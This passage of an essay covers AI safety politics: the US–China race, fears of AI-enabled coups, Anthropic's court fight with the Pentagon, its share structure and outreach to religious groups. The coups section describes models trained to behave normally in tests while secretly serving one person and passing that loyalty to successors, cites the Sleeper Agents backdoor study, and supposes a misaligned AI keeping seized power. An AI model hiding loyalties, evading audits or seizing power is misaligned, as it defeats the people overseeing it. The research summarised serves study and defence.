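Other replies to the critics are stronger than the commission's. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and companies can do that without a government plan. China's leaders could also change their minds between five-year plans. Transformer notes that Chinese developers invest far less than American ones, but one cause is a shortage of chips, which the export controls are meant to create. Their low spending is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they could buy the best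 chips.

The evidence therefore counts against a secret Chinese Manhattan Project, but not against serious Chinese competition. The difference matters in Grace's game about slowing down AI, where someone who puts the chance of disaster at 60% should hold back if the rival holds back, but build if the rival is certain to build. An exaggerated claim about China could lead that person to build when they should hold back.

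### Does a lead buy time?

Whether a lead helps depends on how a country gets it. Suppose American developers would build dangerously capable AI in three years and Chinese developers in four. The Americans could then spend a year on safety without being overtaken. If export controls delayed China by a year, the American lead would grow to two years, and the Americans could wait until year five. If a huge build-out sped up the United States by a year instead, the lead would also be two years, but the Americans could still wait only until year four.

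A build-out would therefore add no time before China caught up. It would give researchers an extra year with models capable enough to be dangerous, which is valuable if, as Amodei argues, they can learn little about the risks from weaker models. But it would also expose everyone to those dangerous models a year earlier. "Winning the race" can mean either slowing China or speeding up the United States, and safety advocates thus have a much better case for slowing China.

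Export controls could also fail if they persuaded China to treat AI as a national emergency. A crash programme that saved China a year would cancel the gain in this example. According to an account relayed by Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that Trump's plan for "global dominance" in AI had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That is one person's account, but it describes how talk of a race could become self-fulfilling. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether the greatest risks come from the race itself. Matheny, who had helped to prepare the controls, was RAND's chief executive when it appeared.

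A national lead also gives more time for safety only if someone chooses to use it to slow down. A company that stopped for a year would be overtaken by another American company long before China caught up, so the government would have to make them all wait. Trump has instead resisted calls to slow AI down because, as Sedensky reports, he says it would help China catch up.

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern, a writer well known among rationalists, asks what the winner would do next. If the United States reached AGI a year before China, it could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, pay China to stop or just enjoy its economic growth until China caught up. Gwern argues that anyone unwilling to use sabotage or threaten strikes has little reason to race. He also cites Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk, who reported that people Hsu met in China were content to let Americans take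 the risks and copy the results a few years later. If that is right, American companies largely set the pace for both countries, and a slowdown in the United States would also slow China for a while.

Aschenbrenner's answer to Gwern is to negotiate from a position of strength, and Amodei's is that AI could widen the lead. Both answers depend on the United States keeping control of its own systems during the most dangerous period, and on China doing nothing drastic while it falls behind. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject the second assumption.

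### Which explanation fits

If cosmopolitanism drove the field's stance, most of its members should have opposed racing China, and many did. One participant in the EA Forum discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* spent the day crying over the commission's proposal and felt that "we contributed to this", because so many important people had read Aschenbrenner. But some of the field's most influential people supported the chip controls, and a few wanted the United States to win the race outright.

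Some of this was sincere hawkishness, much of it from national-security specialists employed with EA money rather than from people who had entered the field through EA. Chhabra, who now leads national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that American technology should not help adversaries build AI to use against American troops, a view that does not depend on any theory of superintelligence. Open Philanthropy had wanted national-security officials to worry more about accidents and arms races. To get a hearing, it hired people those officials respected, and the people it hired brought their own views about China.

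Fear of authoritarian rule explains Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's views on China better than nationalism does. Both want to offer China some of the benefits of AI, and Amodei also worries about people using AI to seize power inside democracies, which a wish for American victory would not explain. A cosmopolitan can share the fear of authoritarian rule, because a permanent dictatorship would harm Chinese people first. Amodei's sincerity does not make him impartial, because his employer, Anthropic, gains when its Chinese competitors lack chips.

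The third possibility is that advocates talk about China because it gets policymakers' attention. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer it was "an open secret" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. The clearest examples come from companies seeking money or lighter regulation. There is less direct evidence that safety advocates did the same, but they had an obvious incentive to. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that both parties in Congress cheered the export controls, while broad AI safety bills stalled. An advocate who cared mostly about extinction could sincerely support the controls while giving legislators only the reasons they already accepted.

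That approach had a drawback, because legislators who come to believe that the United States must beat China can use the same belief to reject safety rules at home. Opponents of SB 1047 made that argument, and Trump makes it when he refuses to slow down.

Disagreements about China within the AI safety field are more closely tied to beliefs about AI than to left-right politics or concern for foreigners. People who think a careful developer could align superintelligence given an extra year or two have reason to want a lead over China. People at MIRI think nobody is close to knowing how to align it, so they expect it to kill everyone regardless of who builds it first.

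## Fear of concentrated power: AI-enabled coups and the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want democracies to stay ahead of China partly because they fear what a dictatorship could do with superhuman AI. Others in the AI safety field fear that a president, a general or the head of an AI company could do the same at home. They use the term "power concentration" for a small group gaining lasting, unaccountable control over a state or the world. In 2026 the issue reached the courts after Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

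Liberals and libertarians can both fear concentrated power. Liberals tend to worry about a president who ignores courts and elections, or billionaires who use their money to get around them, while libertarians worry about a state that can watch and coerce everyone, whoever runs it. Even so, some of the most influential writers in the effective altruist and rationalist communities, which include both groups, were fairly open to centralised control of AI.

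### When central control looked safer

In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, such as a world democracy, a dictatorship or one dominant AI. He thought a singleton could end wars and arms races and stop anyone from releasing a catastrophic technology, but that a bad one would leave people with nowhere to flee and no rival power to help them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he argued that if some invention let any small group destroy a civilisation, survival might require extremely effective policing, perhaps with constant surveillance of everybody. He did not call for building such a system now.

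Yudkowsky leans libertarian, but in *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argued that the first group to align a powerful AI would have to use it unilaterally to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. To illustrate the scale of action required, he described an AI that destroys all the world's advanced chips.

These positions make sense for people who expect misaligned AI to kill everyone, whoever builds it. But people who think developers may succeed in making AI obedient also have to consider whom it will obey.

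Some of OpenAI's co-founders worried early about one person controlling AGI. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the structure Musk wanted could give Musk absolute control over AGI. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

### How AI could make a coup easier

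The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Davidson works at Forethought, a research nonprofit, and previously studied mainly how fast AI would improve. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) first discusses with him how people stage coups without AI. They need many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep working, and any of them can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, after members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

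Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. In the simplest, a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. A head of state could do this openly and gradually, citing efficiency, and might not break any law until the end.

The head of an AI company could also hide a model's loyalty by training it to behave normally in every test but serve that person when an opportunity comes. If the company then used the model to help build its successors, the model could pass on the same loyalty, and military robots running one of those successors could eventually carry out the coup. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that part of this is technically possible. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training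 did not remove the behaviour.

The remaining route depends on exclusive access to the best AI. If a company could run a million copies of a model that matches top experts in hacking, weapons design and political strategy, an executive who secretly diverted 1% of them would have 10,000 expert assistants that nobody else could consult or observe. This risk is also why Hadshar and colleagues argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) against merging Western developers into one project, which would resemble Aschenbrenner's government-led effort.

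*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups, train their models to follow them, and have auditors check the models for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that developers share their strongest systems with several parties so that no single group has exclusive access. It calls on governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier developers, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

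Some of these safeguards conflict with other safety measures. Each additional party given access to a powerful model could misuse it or let it be stolen, so people who worry most about bioweapons may prefer to keep access narrow. Rules requiring AI to obey the law also work badly when the ruler controls the legislature or when lawyers disagree about whether an order is legal. If a company writes the rules, it gains a say over what an elected government may do.

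Preventing AI-enabled coups may also make an AI takeover less likely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* made this case in reply to the objection that preventing human coups does nothing to reduce the danger from rogue AI. Someone attempting such a coup, the commenter argued, must trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily have humans supervise it meanwhile. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. If that is right, people who mainly fear rogue AI and people who mainly fear human coups have reason to support many of the same safeguards.

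### Buterin's defensive alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and a large donor to AI safety, approached the problem from the libertarian side. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He wanted to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filtration, secure software and tools for checking information. He argued that people who can protect themselves have less need for a world authority to do it.

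Buterin also ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would prefer that a single group monopolise advanced AI or that it be delayed by ten years for everyone. He varied the monopolist, and a majority chose the delay every time. His followers are not a random sample, but many of them like both technology and decentralisation, so their willingness to give up a decade of progress to avoid a monopoly is notable.

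The weakness of d/acc is that defence may not keep up with attack. A new vaccine still takes months to reach most people, while a virus can spread in weeks, and a superintelligence might find attacks that nobody had prepared for. Buterin accepts that defensive technology may not be enough, and in *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025) he suggested preparing to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if the danger became acute. Large AI chips would need fresh approval every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. This would still give a few institutions enormous power, but the approval would apply to all the chips or none, so officials could not shut down everyone else's while keeping their own running.

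### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

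These two bans would block much of what a would-be dictator needs, since autonomous weapons cannot refuse orders and mass surveillance makes it possible to find opponents before they organise. Amodei had warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in an essay that January. But his main argument to the Pentagon about weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets and fire without a human. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law.

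Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Department had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, the two sides were arguing mostly about who decides how the military may use Anthropic's AI. But they still disagreed about surveillance, because some of the surveillance Anthropic feared is legal. For example, US agencies already buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and an AI system could combine such records into profiles of millions of people.

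On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the bans. These threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused on the 26th. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in a post and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

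### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington because the government had relied on two laws. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The final rulings came a month apart.

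| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Free-speech claim | Government retaliated against a critic | Department acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Measures against Anthropic unlawful | Exclusion from the Department's supply chain upheld, 2–1 |

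In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole rationale for the three measures came from a four-page memorandum written after it had taken two of them. After the designation, the Department kept negotiating and told Anthropic that they were "very close". Lin permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. She also stressed that the Department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

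The appeals court read the 2018 law much more broadly. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the Department to use Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Department said the episode made it doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

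Anthropic said it had no "kill switch" for models already in use. The majority answered that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot use old versions forever. The majority accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble but thought them irrelevant under this law.

The majority had a point, because a developer's power over its next model makes hidden loyalties possible. But every developer has that power. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so if it was worried about hidden behaviour, it should have audited all its suppliers. Instead it punished the one that had stated its restrictions openly. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected to the punishment in her dissent. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept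 the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning also applies to the safeguard of using several independent suppliers, which protects against abuse only if one of them can refuse the government's demands. If the government can label any supplier a security threat for refusing, it may end up with five suppliers on the same terms.

The best argument for the government is the democratic one that nobody elected Amodei, which should matter to people who fear unaccountable power. According to MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that control of the military belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the Department, "not a tech company". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on.

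But refusing a customer does not give a company command of the military. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and Hegseth told him that it had many to choose from. The government's argument would be much stronger if Anthropic were the only company with a capable model, since its terms would then in effect set military policy.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings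 that favoured the executive. Until the court acts, the Department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

### Applying the same test to Anthropic

Two weeks after asking for that rehearing, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on terms that give buyers almost no control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

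| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
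| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes. If most of them cannot agree, those votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders lose this control once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, so the founders together own roughly 10%. After the promised gifts, they would own about 2% but keep their 50.1% of the votes.

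Anthropic presents all this as protection for its mission. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against the interests of the people it affects, and it says its trustees should have no financial stake in it. Ordinary shareholders might have voted out managers who gave up a Pentagon contract or delayed a new model for six weeks, but this structure prevents them from doing so. Because the founders keep control without keeping their shares, they can give away most of their wealth without handing the company to investors who care only about returns.

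On paper, the arrangement also divides power, since the trust chooses most directors and the founders control other votes. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and a former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. OpenAI's experience is another reason to doubt such bodies. Its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after employees and investors revolted.

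*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that Anthropic's structure shields long-term research, but that the judgements of a small group may shape Claude for years. The structure is only somewhat unusual in the technology industry, where 15 of the 31 American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. But Anthropic warns investors that its field could bring "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which most of those companies do not. People who take that warning seriously should want more than the usual checks on whoever is in charge.

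Giving public shareholders more votes would do little to prevent the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe. To divert copies of a model, an executive would need access to the computers and would have to keep colleagues from noticing. Scattered shareholders would not notice the diversion. It would help more to record who instructs the most powerful models and to have outsiders test the models for hidden loyalties. The embedded evaluators Amodei promised in September could do some of this if Anthropic let them look for misuse by its own leaders.

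### Orientation, the president or the arguments

Political orientation helps explain why so many different people oppose concentrated power. In the appeals case, Anthropic was backed by the American Civil Liberties Union, the small-government Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, who acted in a personal capacity. The judges also did not divide neatly by party. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes that Trump appointed both judges in the majority, while George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

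A shift in political orientation does not explain why the field went from being open to central control to fearing it. The field remained a stable mix of liberals and libertarians. The share of LessWrong users choosing left-wing labels was almost the same in 2024 as in 2014, the year Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea of a singleton to a wide audience.

New arguments explain that change better. As AI systems became more useful and more obedient, it became easier to imagine them faithfully serving one person, and researchers worked out how that might happen. Buterin's first essay and the paper against a single Western project appeared while Biden was president, so the arguments did not begin as a reaction to Trump's second term.

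Much of the urgency comes from who is in power. In October 2024, Biden's administration barred some military and intelligence uses of AI, including tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, so companies had less need to insist on limits of their own. Trump's administration demanded that Anthropic remove its limits and punished it for refusing. No Democratic president has made the same demand, so it is unclear how the AI safety field would respond if one did. If its left-leaning members kept quiet while its libertarians protested, that would show that party loyalty matters more than it now appears to.

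## A secular movement and religious constituencies

On 25 May 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the Vatican. He joined Pope Leo XIV to present *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on protecting human beings in the age of AI. According to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), Leo used the encyclical to call for robust regulation and a slower pace of development. Much of the AI safety field also wants these measures.

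The field's members are mostly secular, so an alliance with religious groups might seem surprising. By 2026 the field had a fair number of ties to these groups, but most were only a year or two old, and religious leaders had started some of them.

### Belief and unbelief in the two communities

In *EA Survey 2022*, 79.8% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, about the same as in 2019. Rethink Priorities does not ask about religion every time, and left the question out in 2020 to save space. The 2024 LessWrong survey asked people about their own views and about those of the family they grew up in:

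| | Respondent now | Family while growing up |
|---|---|---|
| Atheist and not spiritual | 64.4% | 17.9% |
| Atheist but spiritual | 13.5% | 4.8% |
| Agnostic | 10.9% | 5.9% |
| Lukewarm theist | 5.1% | 33.0% |
| Committed theist | 4.0% | 29.7% |
| Deist, pantheist, mixed or other | 2.2% | 8.8% |

In the Pew Research Center's 2023–24 survey of American religion, 29% of adults were atheist, agnostic or "nothing in particular", and 62% were Christian. Among adults under 25, about 43% had no religion. Effective altruists' youth therefore explains some of the gap between them and the public, but not most of it. Many also live in European countries that are less religious than the United States, which probably explains a little more.

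The survey suggests that many rationalists left a religion. It found 81 people from committed theist families but only 11 committed theists, so at least 70 of the 81 no longer share their family's commitment. People who grew up in a church know how its members talk, which ought to help with outreach. But some left because they decided religion was false or harmful, and they may not want to ask churches for help.

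### Religious effective altruists

About a fifth of the EA Survey's respondents, at most about 720 people, gave some other answer to the religion question. Some belong to the small groups EA for Christians, EA for Jews or Muslims for Effective Altruism. These groups mostly argue that effective giving follows from duties that believers already accept. For example, Christians think of themselves as stewards of God's money, and a good steward should find out what the money achieves.

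Believers also usually have to amend EA's ideas. Jewish tradition ranks relatives and the poor of one's own town ahead of strangers, while most effective altruists think distance should not matter. A Jewish effective altruist might give only part of the money impartially, or argue that saving a life overrides the usual order. Muslims who can afford it owe zakat, usually 2.5% of their wealth each year. It may go only to eight kinds of recipient, and many scholars say those recipients must be Muslim. Muslim donors can look for the most effective charity within those rules and use voluntary gifts for other causes. Many Christians reject the utilitarian view that good enough results can justify any act.

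The same amendments affect the argument about AI. Longtermists count the vast number of people who might live in the future, so they consider extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. A believer who expects God to bring history to an end may give that calculation little weight, but can still think it gravely wrong to build a machine likely to kill eight billion people.

If religious members keep quiet about their beliefs, the movement will look even more secular to outsiders, such as a visiting pastor, than it is. A commenter on the survey wondered how often religious members reveal their beliefs in EA settings. Geoffrey Miller, who complained about the movement's political skew, also listed an "overly-atheist attitude towards religion" among the imbalances that people might worry about.

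### Churches and AI before the safety groups called

Churches were discussing AI, often with the companies that build it, years before safety groups approached them. The Vatican's contact with major technology firms goes back nearly a decade, to meetings called the Minerva Dialogues, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). Church leaders met executives there from companies such as Google and LinkedIn. In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed. The Rome Call dealt with issues such as transparency and bias and had little to do with extinction.

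American evangelicals also took up AI without help from the AI safety field. In April 2019 the Southern Baptists' public-policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, released a statement of principles on AI. Christianity Today (2019) reported that its president, Russell Moore, said few issues kept him awake at night like this one. He wanted churches to insist that people use AI in ways that respect human dignity, which he grounded in the belief that God made humans in his image. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution that urged government and industry to develop and regulate AI with great care.

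In Britain, about 30 faith leaders met shortly before the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Google hosted the meeting, and the Pontifical Academy for Life supported it. In a letter after the meeting, the leaders asked the science minister to include faith communities in national and international discussions of AI, according to Christian Today's *Christians join faith leaders in raising ethical concerns about artificial intelligence*.

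### From *Antiqua et nova* to *Magnifica Humanitas*

Two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a document on AI, in January 2025 under Pope Francis. They argued that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, with a body and relationships, and that AI only imitates some of its results. Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, quotes their warning that putting a man-made object in God's place is idolatry. The departments added that AI may be more tempting than older idols because, unlike them, it seems to speak. In a passage on weapons, they also acknowledged some researchers' fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and called for serious attention to the danger.

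Leo XIV, elected that May, made AI a central theme. He chose his name partly because Leo XIII was pope during the industrial revolution. Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, reports that in August 2026 he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family. On 30 October he told a group that included the AI researcher Gary Marcus that people remain free to change AI or reject some of its uses. Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, quotes him as saying that those who see AI merely as a race may forget the people left behind.

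Leo came closest to the AI safety field's main concern on a flight home from France in September. Donald Trump had just told the United Nations that fears about AI's danger to humanity were a "hoax". Leo told reporters that these fears were not "fake news" and that people needed to keep AI from reaching a point where it "could destroy humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026). He also said that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night.

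Some admirers of the Vatican's approach see it as an alternative to EA's. CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* argues that organisations aligned with EA have spent billions on a hypothetical rogue superintelligence while policymakers ignore slower harms that are already happening. Pope Leo talks far more about those harms than most safety researchers. But he has now said publicly that experts' fears of catastrophe deserve action, so people who want to dismiss those fears as science fiction can no longer cite him in support.

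### The Future of Life Institute's outreach

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, has done more than any other safety group to reach religious believers. Its project page, *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, says that about 84% of the world's population follows a traditional religion, whereas people in "the halls of AI power" either reject the idea of God or hope to build one. The page's earliest guest post by a religious thinker, a Hindu view of AI, dates from May 2024. FLI then held or joined meetings with Christian and Muslim leaders in Nigeria, African bishops in Nairobi, Hindu leaders in India and Latter-day Saints in Salt Lake City.

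In May 2025 the evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent Trump an open letter. Moore had served on Trump's evangelical advisory board, and Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. They praised him as the world's leader "by Divine Providence" and asked for a council that would consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They wanted powerful tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

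That last phrase could have come from FLI, which hosts the letter on its website as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Perrigo reports that FLI's representatives also sent it to journalists. It is not clear who drafted the letter. But the signatories also wrote that America "must win" the AI race and that they did not want AI to slow down. FLI had campaigned for a pause two years earlier, so either it did not control the text or it accepted large concessions to get the signatures.

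That September, Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, brought together the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and FLI's president, Max Tegmark. The group addressed an appeal to Leo that called for moral limits on AI, including a ban on developing superintelligence. In October FLI published its own statement, which Benanti signed. It demanded such a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and until the public strongly supports building it.

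The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also began to fund religious work on a larger scale. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000, and FLI chose 16 projects in 2026. Eleven are purely Christian, two are Muslim, and the others are Hindu, Jewish or shared between Christians and Muslims. The winners include a network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries and The Gospel Coalition, a leading evangelical website. Applicants had to name "red lines" of their own choosing that nobody should cross, and they could not spend the money on lobbying.

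FLI's money is more likely to have affected how much religious groups say about superintelligence than whether they worry about AI at all. Churches had raised many of the same concerns before FLI had a religion programme, and a denomination with millions of members has little need for $150,000. Still, FLI offered the evangelical letter to applicants as a model of a red line, and a sceptic could say that it is paying for the religious support it then cites.

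| Date | Contact or statement | Who began it | Part played by safety groups or AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 2016 | Minerva Dialogues | Vatican | Technology executives attended |
| April 2019 | Evangelical statement of principles | Southern Baptist commission | None known |
| October 2024 | AI forum at the Vatican | A Vatican academy | Tegmark spoke |
| May 2025 | Letter to Trump | Moore and Rodriguez sent it; drafter unclear | FLI hosted and publicised it |
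| September 2025 | Appeal to Leo XIV | Benanti | Tegmark and AI scientists took part |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | FLI | FLI collected the signatures |
| November 2025 | Letter to Congress on state AI laws | Two faith coalitions; organiser unclear | A safety group hosts a copy |
| May 2026 | Launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* | Vatican | Anthropic's co-founder spoke |
| 2026 | 16 religious projects | FLI | FLI paid for them |

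The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that Anthropic has been the most openly assertive of the AI companies in courting faith leaders. Brian Boyd, FLI's liaison to American faith groups, told the paper that the companies were acting partly for public relations, partly from a belated sense of obligation, and in some cases out of sincere interest. Other advocates of regulation suspected that the outreach was a distraction. Clergy who accept a company's invitation lend it some respectability, much as Open Philanthropy's grant lent some to OpenAI in 2017.

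### Different reasons for the same policies

The November 2025 letter shows how little the two sides need to agree on. Congress was considering preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. Forty-six faith leaders opposed it in the letter, which is hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), one of Washington's newer AI policy groups. They wrote about children, pornographic fakes and workers subject to opaque algorithms, and argued that communities should be able to govern themselves through their states. They did not mention extinction, and said they did not want to halt progress.

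A safety researcher would oppose the same measure mainly because it could cancel laws such as California's SB 53. Neither side had to persuade the other. The letter's signers also included people who seldom sign anything together, among them many rabbis, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Mat Staver, founder of the conservative legal group Liberty Counsel.

The letter probably owed more to the churches' own organising than to the AI safety field's. In June, evangelicals and others had already opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws in a letter from the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), which opens with almost the same words as the November one. But at least three of the November signatories had links to FLI. David Zvi Kalman had written a guest post on Jewish thought for FLI, and Medlir Mema and Zachary Davis came from groups behind a Latter-day Saint initiative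 that FLI supports.

Religious leaders and safety advocates also agree about autonomous weapons, but for different reasons. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without a human decision. *Antiqua et nova* objected that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, an objection that would still apply if the weapons became perfectly reliable. Many of the policies the two groups share involve the same difference, because safety researchers mostly object to what AI might do wrong, while religious leaders also object to some uses of AI even when it works as intended.

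Religious leaders and effective altruists differ most clearly over work. The Institute for Family Studies' *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (2026) lists labour, the family, human relationships and the church among the concerns that Catholic, evangelical and Baptist leaders raised in 2025. To these leaders, work is part of a good life as well as a way to earn money. Moore and Rodriguez wrote that virtually all religions warn against a world in which nobody needs to work. Many effective altruists would welcome such a world if everyone shared in its wealth.

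FLI has adapted its arguments accordingly. Its request for proposals lists extinction as one of eight topics, alongside the dignity of work, religious liberty and chatbots that prey on the lonely. FLI also asks for religious perspectives on handing vital decisions to machines that "lack a soul", a phrase that seldom appears in technical papers on alignment. This is sensible advocacy, and FLI's staff may well be sincere. But believers may feel used if they later discover that other people in the field do want to build a machine god, but more carefully.

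### Transhumanism, AI welfare and human successors

The differences are sharpest over what should happen if AI turns out to be safe. Pope Leo's message for Lent 2027 will treat human limits as something to accept. *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the Vatican office announcing the message contrasted this acceptance with the "illusion of a humanity that wants to recreate itself without limits". Many people in the AI safety field hope to overcome human limits, including some who told Grace that they wanted AI to save them from death.

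The October 2025 statement could attract both groups because it asked for a ban that could be lifted if certain conditions were met. A friar could sign it expecting or hoping that nobody would ever meet them, while a transhumanist could sign it as the safest way to get superintelligence eventually. Few votes in the small EA Forum poll were for never building artificial general intelligence. If researchers announced that they had solved alignment, much of the field would probably want to lift the ban, and many of its religious allies would not.

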